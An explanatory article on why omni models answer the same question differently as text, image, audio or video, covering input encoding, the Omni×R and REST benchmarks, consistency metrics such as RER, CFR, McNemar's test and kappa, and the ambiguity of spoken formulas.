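# Why omni models can solve a math problem in text yet fail when the same problem is spoken or shown on video

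## How text, speech and video reach the same language model

An omni model is a single AI model that accepts text, images, audio and video. Its answer to a question should not depend on whether the user types it, photographs it, reads it aloud or films it, but it often does. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, call this cross-modal inconsistency, where a modality is the form in which information reaches the model. They find it in open models from 2025 and 2026.

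An older example comes from *Omni×R* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a test that puts the same exam questions into several modalities. The paper includes one question with four responses from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. The question gives the total cost of producing x cameras as C(x) = 2 + x³ and asks for the average and marginal cost at 10 cameras. The average cost is the total, C(10) = 2 + 1000 = 1002, divided by 10 cameras, which is $100.20. The marginal cost, roughly the cost of one more camera, is the derivative C′(x) = 3x², which at 10 cameras is 3·10² = $300. The prompt told the model to think step by step and to end with the letter of an option.

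| Form of the question | Average cost | Marginal cost | Letter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | $100.20 | $300 | J |
| Text | $100.20 | not computed | J |
| Image | $100.20 | $300 | E |
| Audio | $102 | $363 | D |
| Video | none given | none given | C |

When the model was given the problem as text, it worked out the average, stopped there, and picked J as the closest option. Chen and colleagues count J as correct, so the model got full marks even though it had done only half the work. It finished the work when given the problem as an image and got both numbers right, but chose the wrong letter.

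In its response to the audio, the model found the right total, $1,002, but then gave 1002/10 as 102. It wrote the derivative as 3(2 + x)², which is the derivative of (2 + x)³, and put its value at 363, although 3·12² is 432. The wrong derivative may have come from the spoken wording, since "two plus x cubed" could mean either 2 + x³ or (2 + x)³. But the model had used the right expression one line earlier to get 1002, and no ambiguity in the recording explains the division error. It chose D, which pairs $102 with $301. Chen and colleagues' caption describes this response as having no reasoning, but the response they print includes the steps above. Given the video, which showed the question's words in succession, the model answered only "The answer is C."

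One response per version is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model pick partly at random among likely next words, so a second run might have given different answers. The model is also dated. It scored 69.9% on the text version of Omni×R's questions, which come from the MMLU-Pro exam, and by September 2026 the best text score on that exam was 92.38%, according to Vals AI's *Archived Benchmark* (2026). The example is still useful because the errors behind its wrong answers occur in different places, and finding them requires following each input into the model.

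### From characters, pixels and sound to vectors

A language model computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Every input has to become a sequence of them first.

Text takes the shortest path to the model. A tokenizer splits it into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up one vector for each token. Google DeepMind's open Gemma 4 models have a vocabulary of 262,000 entries and split numbers into digits, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), so "1002" becomes four tokens. The symbols don't have to be recognised from sound or images, so the exponent in x³ reaches the model as an exponent.

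The model first cuts an image into small square patches. An encoder, the part of the model that turns an image or a sound into vectors, then processes the patches together. The Gemma team gives a toy example with a limit of ten vectors. The software shrinks the picture until it holds 72 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and after encoding, a last step merges each block of nine into one, which leaves eight vectors for the language model. The real limits range from 70 to 1,120 vectors per image, and the choice of limit matters most when the picture is full of writing. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scores 88.4 on InfographicVQA, a test of questions about infographics, with 1,120 vectors per image, but only 58.7 with 280. The same reduction lowers its score on MATH-Vision, a set of maths problems with pictures, only from 79.7 to 76.7.

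Omni models usually convert sound into a spectrogram, a record of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. An audio encoder then turns successive slices of the spectrogram into vectors. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, each vector covers about 160 milliseconds (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026), which is around the length of a syllable. The vectors carry the speaker's voice and the background noise along with the words, and the model has no written version of the question unless it writes one.

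Video is a series of still frames, and the model gets only a sample of them. Google's earlier documentation for Gemini, quoted in *How does Gemini process videos?*, gave a rate of one frame per second, with 258 tokens for each frame and 32 for each second of sound. It warned that fast action could get lost between frames. If a video has sound, a typical omni model splits the video into short time windows and places each window's picture vectors and sound vectors side by side, as *OmniScope* (2026) describes. Qwen3.5-Omni also puts a timestamp in seconds, as ordinary text, before each piece of video.

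All of these vectors end up in one sequence. The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes how a small open model does this. The prompt contains placeholder tokens where the picture or recording belongs, and the software overwrites their vectors with the encoder's output. The sequence then passes through the backbone, the shared language model that processes every input after encoding and produces the answer. The same backbone therefore processes the camera-cost question whether someone typed it or read it aloud, but the vectors it receives are different.

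Separate encoders are common but not necessary. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) uses a single encoder for pictures and sound. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder. One matrix multiplication turns each image patch into a vector, and a similar step converts each 40 milliseconds of raw sound. This model translates speech about as well as a smaller Gemma 4 with an audio encoder, but its backbone is much larger and presumably handles recognition. When such a model misreads its input, the error cannot be attributed to a particular component.

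### One model in detail

NVIDIA published the weights of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni in April 2026, and its report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), is detailed enough to trace a problem through the model. The backbone is a language model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. An image encoder and an audio encoder each send vectors to the backbone through their own projector, a small network that converts the vectors into the form the backbone accepts.

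The model cuts a 512-by-512-pixel photograph of the camera-cost question into 1,024 patches and later merges them four to one, so 256 vectors reach the backbone. The audio encoder produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds of speech, so a 20-second reading of the question becomes about 250 vectors. For video, the model fuses each pair of consecutive frames before encoding them, which halves the number of vectors. Fusing frames changed NVIDIA's scores on ordinary video tests by about a point or less. But if a video shows one word per frame, as many of Omni×R's do, each fused pair would contain two different words.

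The backbone was trained on text first. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists web pages, code and scientific text among the training data, including one collection of 2.5 trillion tokens. The supervised training that added vision and audio used about 467 billion tokens, some of them text. NVIDIA introduced audio through transcription, starting with an encoder built for speech recognition, and left the backbone unchanged through both audio-only stages. When it later trained all the parts together, image data made up 53.4% of the tokens and audio reasoning data 4.4%. The backbone has therefore had far more training in solving written problems than spoken ones.

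Adding speech and video also lowers the model's scores on text tasks. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the omni model scores 82.1 and the original backbone scores 89.1. On MMLU-Pro, the omni model scores one point lower.

The Qwen team instead mixed text, images, audio and video from early in pretraining, and reports no loss in text or vision performance compared with its other models of the same size. If training on text first were the whole cause of cross-modal inconsistency, models trained on mixed data from early on should show much less of it.

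### Reading, transcribing and reasoning

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of writing into text, and speech recognition turns a recording of speech into text. Researchers score both by comparing the model's transcript with the correct text. The character error rate is (S + I + D)/N, where S, I and D are the numbers of characters the model substituted, inserted and deleted, and N is the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate applies the same formula to words. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni has a word error rate of 1.57% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings of audiobooks and 11.09% on AMI, a set of recorded meetings.

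Low error rates like the first are less reassuring for mathematics than for conversation, because a lost exponent counts as a single character but changes the whole problem. An omni model also answers a spoken question without transcribing it first, so a good transcription score shows that the model can recover the words when asked to, but doesn't show whether it makes full use of them in other tasks.

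Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A language model produces one token at a time and can draw on everything it has already written. Once it has written "1002", for example, it can easily divide that number by ten. A model that immediately gives an answer letter has to do all the mathematics in the computation for its first few tokens.

NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3 Nano Omni with written reasoning switched on and off. Turning it on raises the model's score from 71.9 to 82.8 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, but lowers it from 85.1 to 81.0 on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs. Written reasoning therefore helps the model work out a problem but does little to help it read the problem.

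### Where a spoken or filmed problem can go wrong

The model can fail by misperceiving the problem, never starting to reason, reasoning badly, or reporting the wrong answer after reasoning well.

Chen and colleagues give a clear example of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, misperceiving a problem. Asked to find 4(3/4)% of $24.85, it gave the correct answer, $1.18, when the problem was in text. From video it read the problem as 4/3 of $24.85 and answered $33.13, and from an image it read it as 3/4 of $24.85 and answered $18.64. Both times it did the arithmetic correctly but on the wrong problem. The recording can also cause some of the errors. Before making their audio, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite each equation in words, so that x² − 5x − 4 ≤ 10 became "x squared minus five x minus four less than or equal to ten". This step sometimes loses brackets and exponents, so a human listener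 could also misunderstand the problem.

Gemini 1.5 Flash's bare "C" in response to the video looks like a failure to start reasoning. Given the same typed instruction each time, the model wrote out some reasoning for 89.1% of the text questions but only 23.4% of the video ones. It is hard to tell from a bare letter whether the model read the video perfectly and skipped the reasoning, or recovered too little of the question to reason about it. Live voice assistants have a further reason to skip written steps, because the user is waiting in silence. The larger Qwen3.5-Omni model can begin its spoken reply 435 milliseconds after audio input, by its developers' calculation.

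The audio response contains errors in the reasoning itself, a wrong division and a wrong derivative, but such errors also happen in text. In the percentage problem, GPT-4o's text response multiplied $24.85 by 0.0475 and got 1.179875 instead of 1.180375, an error hidden by rounding to the nearest cent. Mistakes in the working of spoken problems are therefore evidence of an effect of speech only if they are more frequent than on the same problems in text.

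Reporting is the least interesting of the four failures and the easiest to overlook. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the image question this way, with $100.20 and $300 both on the page. NVIDIA had a related problem in training, because image models fresh from supervised training often make surface errors in the format of their answers. It gave partial credit for these answers so that a correct solution would not score zero. Exam-style tests rarely give such credit. On a test that marks only the letter, Gemini's image response scores zero despite its correct working, the same as the bare "C".

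## What counts as the same problem, and how inconsistency is measured

The accuracy drop is a model's accuracy on the text version of a set of questions minus its accuracy on the same questions in another modality, in percentage points. A model can have an accuracy drop of zero and still be very inconsistent. Suppose it answers 100 questions, first as text and then as audio, and gets 60 right each time, but answers only 40 of the questions correctly both times.

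| | Right from audio | Wrong from audio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from text | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong from text | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model solves 80 of the questions in at least one modality, but 40 of those in only one. Anyone who saw only the two scores would conclude that it makes no difference whether the questions are typed or spoken.

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), which presents each question as text, as an image of that text, and as a mixture of the two. On REST's set of 150 algebra puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from 2025, got 48.0% right from text, 48.7% from images and 46.0% from the mixture. It solved 71.3% of the puzzles in at least one form, but only about a quarter in all three.

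### Three measures from REST

REST has three measures that compare answers question by question. Let N be the number of questions, and let S(q) be the number of modalities in which the model answers question q correctly, from 0 to 3 in REST.

- The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the number of questions that receive the same answer in every modality, right or wrong, divided by N.
- The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) is the number of questions with 1 ≤ S(q) < 3, divided by the number with S(q) ≥ 1. In words, it is the share of solved questions that the model did not solve in every modality.
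- Max modal coverage is the number of questions with S(q) ≥ 1, divided by N.

Here is an invented result for 100 questions.

| Outcome | Questions | Same answer throughout (RER) | Solved at least once (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all three modalities | 70 | yes | yes |
| Right in one or two | 12 | no | yes |
| Wrong, with the same wrong answer each time | 8 | yes | no |
| Wrong, with differing answers | 10 | no | no |

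The RER is (70 + 8)/100 = 78%. The CFR is 12/(70 + 12) = 14.6%, and coverage is 82%.

Eight percentage points of that RER come from repeated errors. A model that answered "C" to everything would have an RER of 100%. On one set of school word problems, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny has an RER of 20.3%, but its coverage and CFR imply that it got only about 0.2% of the problems right in all three forms. It may have been copying an example answer from its instructions, which van Sprang and colleagues saw it do on another task.

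The CFR leaves out questions that the model never solves, including those where it repeats the same error. It also doesn't show which modality is better, since the model could have solved all 12 questions only from text, or the successes could be spread evenly across modalities. Lucky guesses inflate the CFR too. On a test with four options, a model that guessed at random in each of three modalities would get at least one guess right on 57.8% of the questions and all three right on 1.6%, for a CFR of 97.3%. A weak model can therefore have a very high CFR on a multiple-choice exam even if modality makes no difference.

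Coverage is the score the model would get if someone always picked the best modality for each question, which requires knowing the answers. It also rises with the number of attempts, so three attempts at the text version alone would raise it too. An RER from a test with three modalities isn't directly comparable to one from a test with four, because each extra version adds another chance of disagreement.

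### What a fair comparison needs

These measures isolate the effect of modality only if nothing else changes. The versions have to contain identical information, and the same model has to receive them with the same instructions. The model has to be able to perceive the input, and it shouldn't have seen the questions in training. Researchers also need a baseline for how often its answers change when they run the same version twice.

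Some of the most striking comparisons don't meet the requirement to use the same model. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare voice assistants with separate text models, such as OpenAI's GPT-realtime with GPT-5. They say they cannot isolate the effect of modality because the systems also differ in architecture and training. VERA is therefore more informative about how the products perform than about why they differ.

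Response limits and marking should also be the same across modalities. A cap on response length penalises whichever modality leads to longer working. REST allows 1,024 tokens for most questions and 2,048 for the algebra puzzles, because 1,024 was not always enough. Its marking software treats an answer in the wrong format as wrong, whereas Omni×R uses a model to extract the final answers. Strict marking distorts the comparison if formatting mistakes are more common in one modality.

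To check whether each model could read the images, van Sprang and colleagues asked it to transcribe every one. Their main results include only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly. This check could miss a dropped minus sign, but they found negligible differences when they also included mathematical symbols. As with speech, a perfect transcript doesn't guarantee that the model reads the question correctly while solving it.

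Memorised questions can distort the comparison in either direction. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 99.1% on the text version of GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Chen and colleagues suspected that the problems had been in its training data, so they built Omni×R from a newer exam. A model that has memorised a problem may recognise it from a fragment of a recording, which would hide its failure to hear the rest. But training data usually contain the written form of a question, so memorisation might help more with text than with speech and exaggerate the drop in accuracy between them.

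The algebra puzzles in REST avoid both problems because van Sprang and colleagues generated them for the test. Three to five letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9, the clues are equations such as 2A + B = 15, and the model has to find the value of an expression such as 3B − A + 2C. The puzzles are also easy to read from an image because they use few symbols.

Even without speech, it takes care to give a model the same information in each format. The font that Chen and colleagues used for their images could not draw symbols such as ∞ and ≥, so they replaced these with LaTeX typesetting code. Some images therefore presumably contain code where the text question has a symbol. Their video questions had up to 552 frames, but GPT-4o accepted at most 250 images, so they dropped the rest, and for the longest questions GPT-4o received less than half of the video. The REST team excluded questions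 that contained LaTeX or were longer than 800 characters, which makes the comparison cleaner but also removes much of the difficult mathematics.

### Differences that arise by chance

A model may answer differently when it receives the same version of a problem twice, and this rerun noise can look just like cross-modal inconsistency. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 100 questions and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 80. It will get about 60 right on each run. Over two runs, it will get about 40 right both times, 20 right only the first time, 20 right only the second time, and 20 wrong both times. These numbers match the first table, even though the modality did not change.

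Real models are not this evenly uncertain, but an RER or CFR is still hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gives different answers to the same input. Omni×R used a temperature of 0.7, which leaves room for a good deal of variation between runs. Van Sprang and colleagues used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token, except for GPT-5-mini, which doesn't offer the setting. This removes most of the randomness, though tiny rounding differences on shared hardware can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. Neither paper reports repeat runs.

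The remedy is to run every version several times and compare disagreement between modalities with disagreement within a single modality. For an RER based on three modalities, the natural baseline is the share of questions that get the same answer in three runs of the text version. At temperature 0, rewording the text slightly would also help. A model that is almost undecided between two answers may repeat the same one in every identical run, then switch after any small change, including a change of modality.

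McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, solves part of the problem. It uses only the questions on which the two versions differ. Let b be the number that the model gets right from text and wrong from audio, and c the number for which the reverse holds. If modality makes no difference, each of these questions is equally likely to fall on either side. The exact form of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models, gives the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b and c did. A common approximation, used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

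χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

When modality makes no difference, χ² exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right from text and 60 from audio. If it lost 15 questions and gained 5 from text to audio, χ² is 81/20 = 4.05, which is just significant at the usual 5% level. If it lost 30 and gained 20, accuracy still drops ten points, but χ² is 81/50 = 1.62, and the drop could easily be luck. The ratio of losses to gains, b/c, is 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports this ratio for the same models given the same programming problems under different prompts.

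Rerun noise adds to b and c about equally, so it doesn't create false drops in McNemar's test, although it makes real ones harder to detect. But the test can detect only a drop in accuracy, however inconsistent the model is. In the first table, b and c are both 20, so χ² is almost zero and the test detects nothing.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports it alongside McNemar's test. In the first table, the two versions agree on whether the model is right or wrong for 60% of the questions. Two unrelated sets of answers that were each 60% right would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa detects the inconsistency, but like RER and CFR it needs a rerun baseline, because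 the noisy model described above has the same kappa.

A statistically significant result doesn't correct for an unfair comparison. Lin and colleagues compared GPT-5 with GPT-realtime using McNemar's test and found p < 0.001. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the difference could come from the modality, the models, or both.

### Formulas read aloud

A legible image of a typed question contains the same symbols as the question itself, but a recording does not. Written mathematics uses brackets, fraction bars and root signs to show which parts belong together, and spoken English often leaves them out. For example, "one over x plus two" can mean 1/x + 2 or 1/(x + 2), which equal 2.5 and 0.25 when x is 2. A careful speaker can pause after "x" to indicate the first or say "one over the quantity x plus two" for the second, but a text-to-speech program reads out whatever wording it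 receives.

A problem can become ambiguous when it is spoken. *Towards Spoken Mathematical Reasoning* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to put 100 random problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, into spoken form. Human annotators judged 32 of the spoken versions to be potentially ambiguous. One problem defines f(x) = x⁷ − 3x³ + 2 and g(x) = f(x + 1), and asks for the sum of the coefficients of g. In the spoken version, g of x equals "f of x plus one", which could also mean f(x) + 1. The sum of a polynomial's coefficients is its value at 1, so the intended answer is g(1) = f(2) = 128 − 24 + 2 = 106. The other reading gives f(1) + 1 = 1. A model that answers 1 is marked wrong even though it correctly solved a valid reading of the spoken problem.

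Punctuation in a transcript can show where part of a formula ends. In *MathBridge* (2024), one model trained to turn spoken formulas back into LaTeX seemed to rely on a comma to identify where the expression after "the square root of" ends. In a recording, a pause has to mark that point instead.

Formulas have no standard spoken wording that a test could adopt. Volbach and Schlippe (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Verbalize Mathematical Formulas?*, collected readings of 120 formulas from six scientific fields. Two experts checked and edited drafts from five language models, and the result was an average of 3.7 acceptable plain readings per formula. The readings differed most often over brackets and other grouping symbols. A test could instead read out the symbols literally. *Author Intent* (2024), a paper about mathematics on the web, gives the example of |x| as "vertical bar x vertical bar".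 This is unambiguous, but it takes nine syllables where the usual reading takes six. Few people talk that way, and models have presumably had little training on it.

The main tests of spoken problems vary in how carefully they handle ambiguity. Chen and colleagues turned Omni×R's equations into words using a prompt that doesn't mention ambiguity, and they report no check for it, so ambiguous recordings may account for some of the accuracy drop they found for audio.

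VERA's preparation is much more elaborate. Lin and colleagues started with about 22,000 questions from existing text tests and kept 2,931. One model rejected questions that needed a diagram or contained terms without a clear pronunciation. Another rewrote the rest as natural speech, with numbers and symbols in words and breaks where a speaker would pause. A third scored the results for clarity and for whether they preserved the reasoning. The researchers then checked 200 items by hand and found the meaning and logic intact. Still, under the rewriting instructions, "sqrt(n)" becomes "square root of n", which doesn't mark where the root ends, so in a longer expression only a well-placed pause would show what the root covers.

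Wei and colleagues dealt with ambiguity most directly. For their own test, they used GPT-4o to flag ambiguous wordings, removed those problems, and had people check the rest until they had 500. The drawback is that the remaining problems probably have simpler formulas.

Writing formulas out in words can make a problem harder for a model, even when the wording is unambiguous. Wei and colleagues gave five language models from 2024 the 500 problems as text, once with LaTeX formulas and once with the formulas in words. Every model did worse on the second version, by between 1.6 and 9.8 points. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 53.2% to 43.4%, and to 36.4% when it received a speech recogniser's transcript of the recordings. The wording therefore accounted for more than half of its 16.8-point drop. Comparing a LaTeX question with a recording mixes the effect of wording with that of recognising speech, and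 separating them requires a third version, with the spoken wording as text. VERA largely avoids this problem, because Lin and colleagues report giving the text models the same prompts as the voice models.

People also find spoken mathematics difficult because they can't look back at a recording. *Author Intent* stresses that listeners need a way to review parts of a complicated expression. The competition problems in VERA take an average of 44 seconds to read aloud, and Lin and colleagues limited the questions to three or four important items to avoid overloading the listener's memory. The limit makes sense for a voice assistant's users, but it matters less for the model, because the whole recording normally stays in its input sequence, where the backbone can use any part of it at any time. Unless a system discards or compresses earlier audio, forgetting the start of the question is a poor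 explanation for a wrong answer.

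## The same exam question as text, image, audio and video

Omni×R converts each of 1,400 written exam questions into an image, an audio recording and a video, and compares a model's scores across the versions. Chen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, released it in October 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2025. They describe it as the first benchmark to measure how much an omni model's behaviour changes with the modality of a question. The main results come from seven 2024 models: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Only the two Gemini models could take all four modalities. OpenAI did not yet offer developers audio input, and Claude accepted at most five images at a time, which ruled out video.

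### How the converter works

The converter, Omnify, makes an image by drawing the words of the question in black on a white background. Chen and colleagues considered an image generator such as DALL-E 3, but they could not check that a generated picture contained everything needed to answer the question. They expected a model to score as well on drawn text as on typed text.

To make a recording, Gemini 1.5 Pro puts any equations into words, and Google's text-to-speech program then reads the result aloud. The recordings last 7 to 251 seconds and average 32.

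To make a video, the converter splits the text into single words, draws each on its own frame of 300 by 100 pixels, and shows one frame per second. The videos average 117 frames, so a typical question takes about two minutes to watch, compared with about half a minute to hear. The videos contain no scene or meaningful motion. They test whether a model can reassemble a text from separate words, which is harder than reading a page and very different from watching a teacher at a blackboard.

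In the main test, the instruction to think step by step stayed in typed text. Only the question and its answer options changed modality.

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, with 100 from each of its 14 subjects, which include law, history and philosophy as well as mathematics, physics and engineering. Omni×R doesn't report scores by subject, so it can't show whether calculation suffers more than recall when a question is spoken or shown on video. Most questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%.

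The researchers thought GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had probably been memorised, so they used MMLU-Pro instead. MMLU-Pro came out after the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro they tested, but it builds on the older MMLU exam, so some of its questions may also have been in the training data. Scores on the two rejected sets are still useful for comparison.

| Accuracy (%) | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
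|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.1 | 92.5 | 86.8 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.3 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 63.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.5 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 63.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.3 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 40.3 |

Pro's accuracy falls 18.8 points from text to video on GSM8K, less than half its drop on MMLU-Pro. Memorisation could explain the difference, but GSM8K's problems are also easy and have no list of options to read. ARC-Challenge does have options, and Pro's accuracy falls 31.9 points there, even though the questions may be just as familiar. Having to read the options and pick the right letter may matter as much as memorisation.

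### Scores in each modality

These are the main results on MMLU-Pro. A dash means that the model could not take that kind of input.

| Accuracy (%) | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5 | 57.3 | 56.6 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69.9 | 36.3 | 53.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 60.1 | – | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.6 | 48.5 | – | 18.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.7 | 26.9 | – | – |
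| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.4 | 18.8 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.5 | 9.9 | – | – |

Every model scored lower on the image, audio and video versions than on text. With 1,400 questions, the margin of error on a single score is at most about 2.6 points, so even the smallest drop, GPT-4o's 11.4 points on images, is too large to be due to chance.

A model's text score is a poor predictor of its image score. The text scores all lie within eight points of each other, while the image scores range from 60.1% down to 9.9%, which is no better than guessing. Claude 3 Opus has the highest text score in the table but scores 50.8 points lower when the same words are in a picture. Whether images are harder than audio depends on the model. Pro does about equally well on both, while Flash does far better on audio. Video is the hardest modality for every model that could take it.

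Chen and colleagues don't say which questions each model got right in which modality, so we can calculate only a minimum for the cross-modality failure rate (CFR). Pro can't have solved more than 36.3% of the questions in all four modalities, because that is its score on video, and it solved at least 77.5% in one or more. Its CFR is therefore at least 1 − 36.3/77.5, or 53%. The minimum is 78% for Flash and 26% for GPT-4o, which was tested in only three modalities. Random variation between runs would raise a measured CFR, but it can't explain these minimums, because they come from differences in overall accuracy.

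The open models tested also did worse outside text, although two Qwen models lost fairly little on images. The 72-billion-parameter model fell from 70.1% on text to 63.5% on images, and the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 46.5% to 38.8%, both smaller drops than GPT-4o's. On video, the two models scored only 11.0% and 7.2%. Reka Flash, which also takes audio, fell from 62.5% on text to 16.3% on audio, 9.4% on images and 6.6% on video. A score well below 10% suggests that the model often failed to choose any option, since picking letters at random would do better.

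### Did the models skip the reasoning?

Chen and colleagues noticed that Gemini 1.5 Flash often gave very short answers to questions that weren't in text, despite the instruction to think step by step. They counted each model's response as containing reasoning unless it began with a phrase such as "the answer is" and had fewer than 40 words. By this count, Flash wrote out reasoning for 89.1% of the text questions, 82.3% of the audio ones, 54.3% of the images and 23.4% of the videos, and its accuracy fell in the same order.

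The other models break the pattern. The table sets the share of bare answers against the accuracy drop.

| Model and modality | Bare answers (%) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, audio | 17.7 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, image | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, video | 76.6 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, audio | 6.0 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, image | 6.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, video | 8.7 | 41.2 |
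| GPT-4o, image | 0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o, video | 0.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, video | 4.3 | 54.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, image | 0 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, image | 27.2 | 62.6 |

Skipped reasoning can't be the general explanation for the drops in Omni×R. Even if GPT-4o had got all its bare video answers wrong, and would have got them all right by reasoning, that would account for only 0.9 of the 18.4 points it lost. For Pro on video, bare answers could account for at most 8.7 of the 41.2 points lost. Claude 3 Opus gave no bare answers on images and still lost 50.8 points.

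Flash gave enough bare answers in each modality to account for the whole drop, so they could be the cause. But as with the camera-cost video, a bare answer may only be a symptom of the model failing to read the question.

The count is also crude. A reply saying that the model can't see a question would count as reasoning because it doesn't begin with "the answer is", and so would a paragraph of confused working. The figures of 100% for Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet mean only that neither model gave a short, bare answer. Some of their responses may have contained no useful reasoning.

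### Did they misread the question?

The second test in Omni×R is extract-then-answer. The model is first asked to extract the text from the image, recording or video. The same model then gets its transcript as an ordinary text question, with the usual instruction to think step by step. If the transcript is perfect, this second step is identical to the text version of the test, so any remaining drop in accuracy from the text version should come mostly from errors in the transcript.

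Chen and colleagues combined this with a test of layout. Their original images ran the ten options together in a paragraph, while a second set listed each option separately, with its letter in front. For the Gemini and Claude models, the paper's main table compares direct answers on the cramped images with extract-then-answer on the clearer ones. This makes Flash appear to rise from 36.3% to 68.1% through transcription alone. On the cramped images alone, transcription raised its score from 36.3% to 61.3%.

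| Accuracy (%) | Cramped, direct | Cramped, transcribed first | Clear, direct | Clear, transcribed first | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.3 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.3 | 61.3 | 43.6 | 68.1 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.1 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 | 58.4 | 52.1 | 61.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 26.9 | 36.4 | 33.5 | 62.6 | 77.7 |
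| Claude 3 Sonnet | 18.8 | 26.6 | 28.9 | 48.1 | 77.4 |

The clearer layout raised every model's direct score by 3.6 to 10.1 points. Part of the image drop in the main results therefore came from bad typesetting. With the clearer images, GPT-4o's drop shrank from 11.4 points to 6.0.

Flash recovered 25.0 of its 33.6 lost points by transcribing the cramped images first. Its encoder must have been passing on most of the question's content, or the transcripts would have been useless. This rules out the kind of misreading in which the words never reach the backbone, but it doesn't show what went wrong when Flash answered directly. The gain could have come from having clean text to work from, or from turning the task into a text question, which Flash nearly always reasons about.

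Claude 3 Opus's results are more informative because it gave no bare answers to begin with. Transcribing the cramped images raised its score to only 36.4%, still 41.3 points below its text score, but it reached 62.6% when it transcribed the clear ones. Only the layout had changed, so misreading cramped text lowered Opus's score by at least 26 points in that test. Its character error rate supports this, since it fell from 0.19 on the cramped images to 0.05 on the clear ones.

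But even on the clear images, which it could transcribe well, Opus got only 33.5% right when it answered directly, and 29.1 points more when it transcribed them first. If its direct responses did contain real reasoning, the model was reasoning from a worse version of the question than it could write down. GPT-4o's percentage problem illustrates how this could happen, since the model did careful arithmetic on a number it had misread.

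The clearer layout seems to do more than make the text easier to read. GPT-4o's character error rate is 0.11 with either layout, and its score after transcription hardly changes, but its direct score rises by 5.4 points with the clearer one. A list may make it easier to match a finished calculation to the right letter, the step Flash got wrong on the camera-cost question.

With audio, transcribing the question first raised Pro's score from 56.6% to 69.9% and Flash's from 53.9% to 63.6%. At most 6 points of Pro's 13.3-point gain can come from replacing bare answers with reasoning, so most of it must come from questions where the model had already written more than a bare answer. Pro still scored 7.6 points lower than it did on text, and Flash 6.3 points lower. The remaining gap could come from transcription errors, or from equations that became ambiguous when Gemini put them into words. Even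 a perfect transcript would contain that ambiguity.

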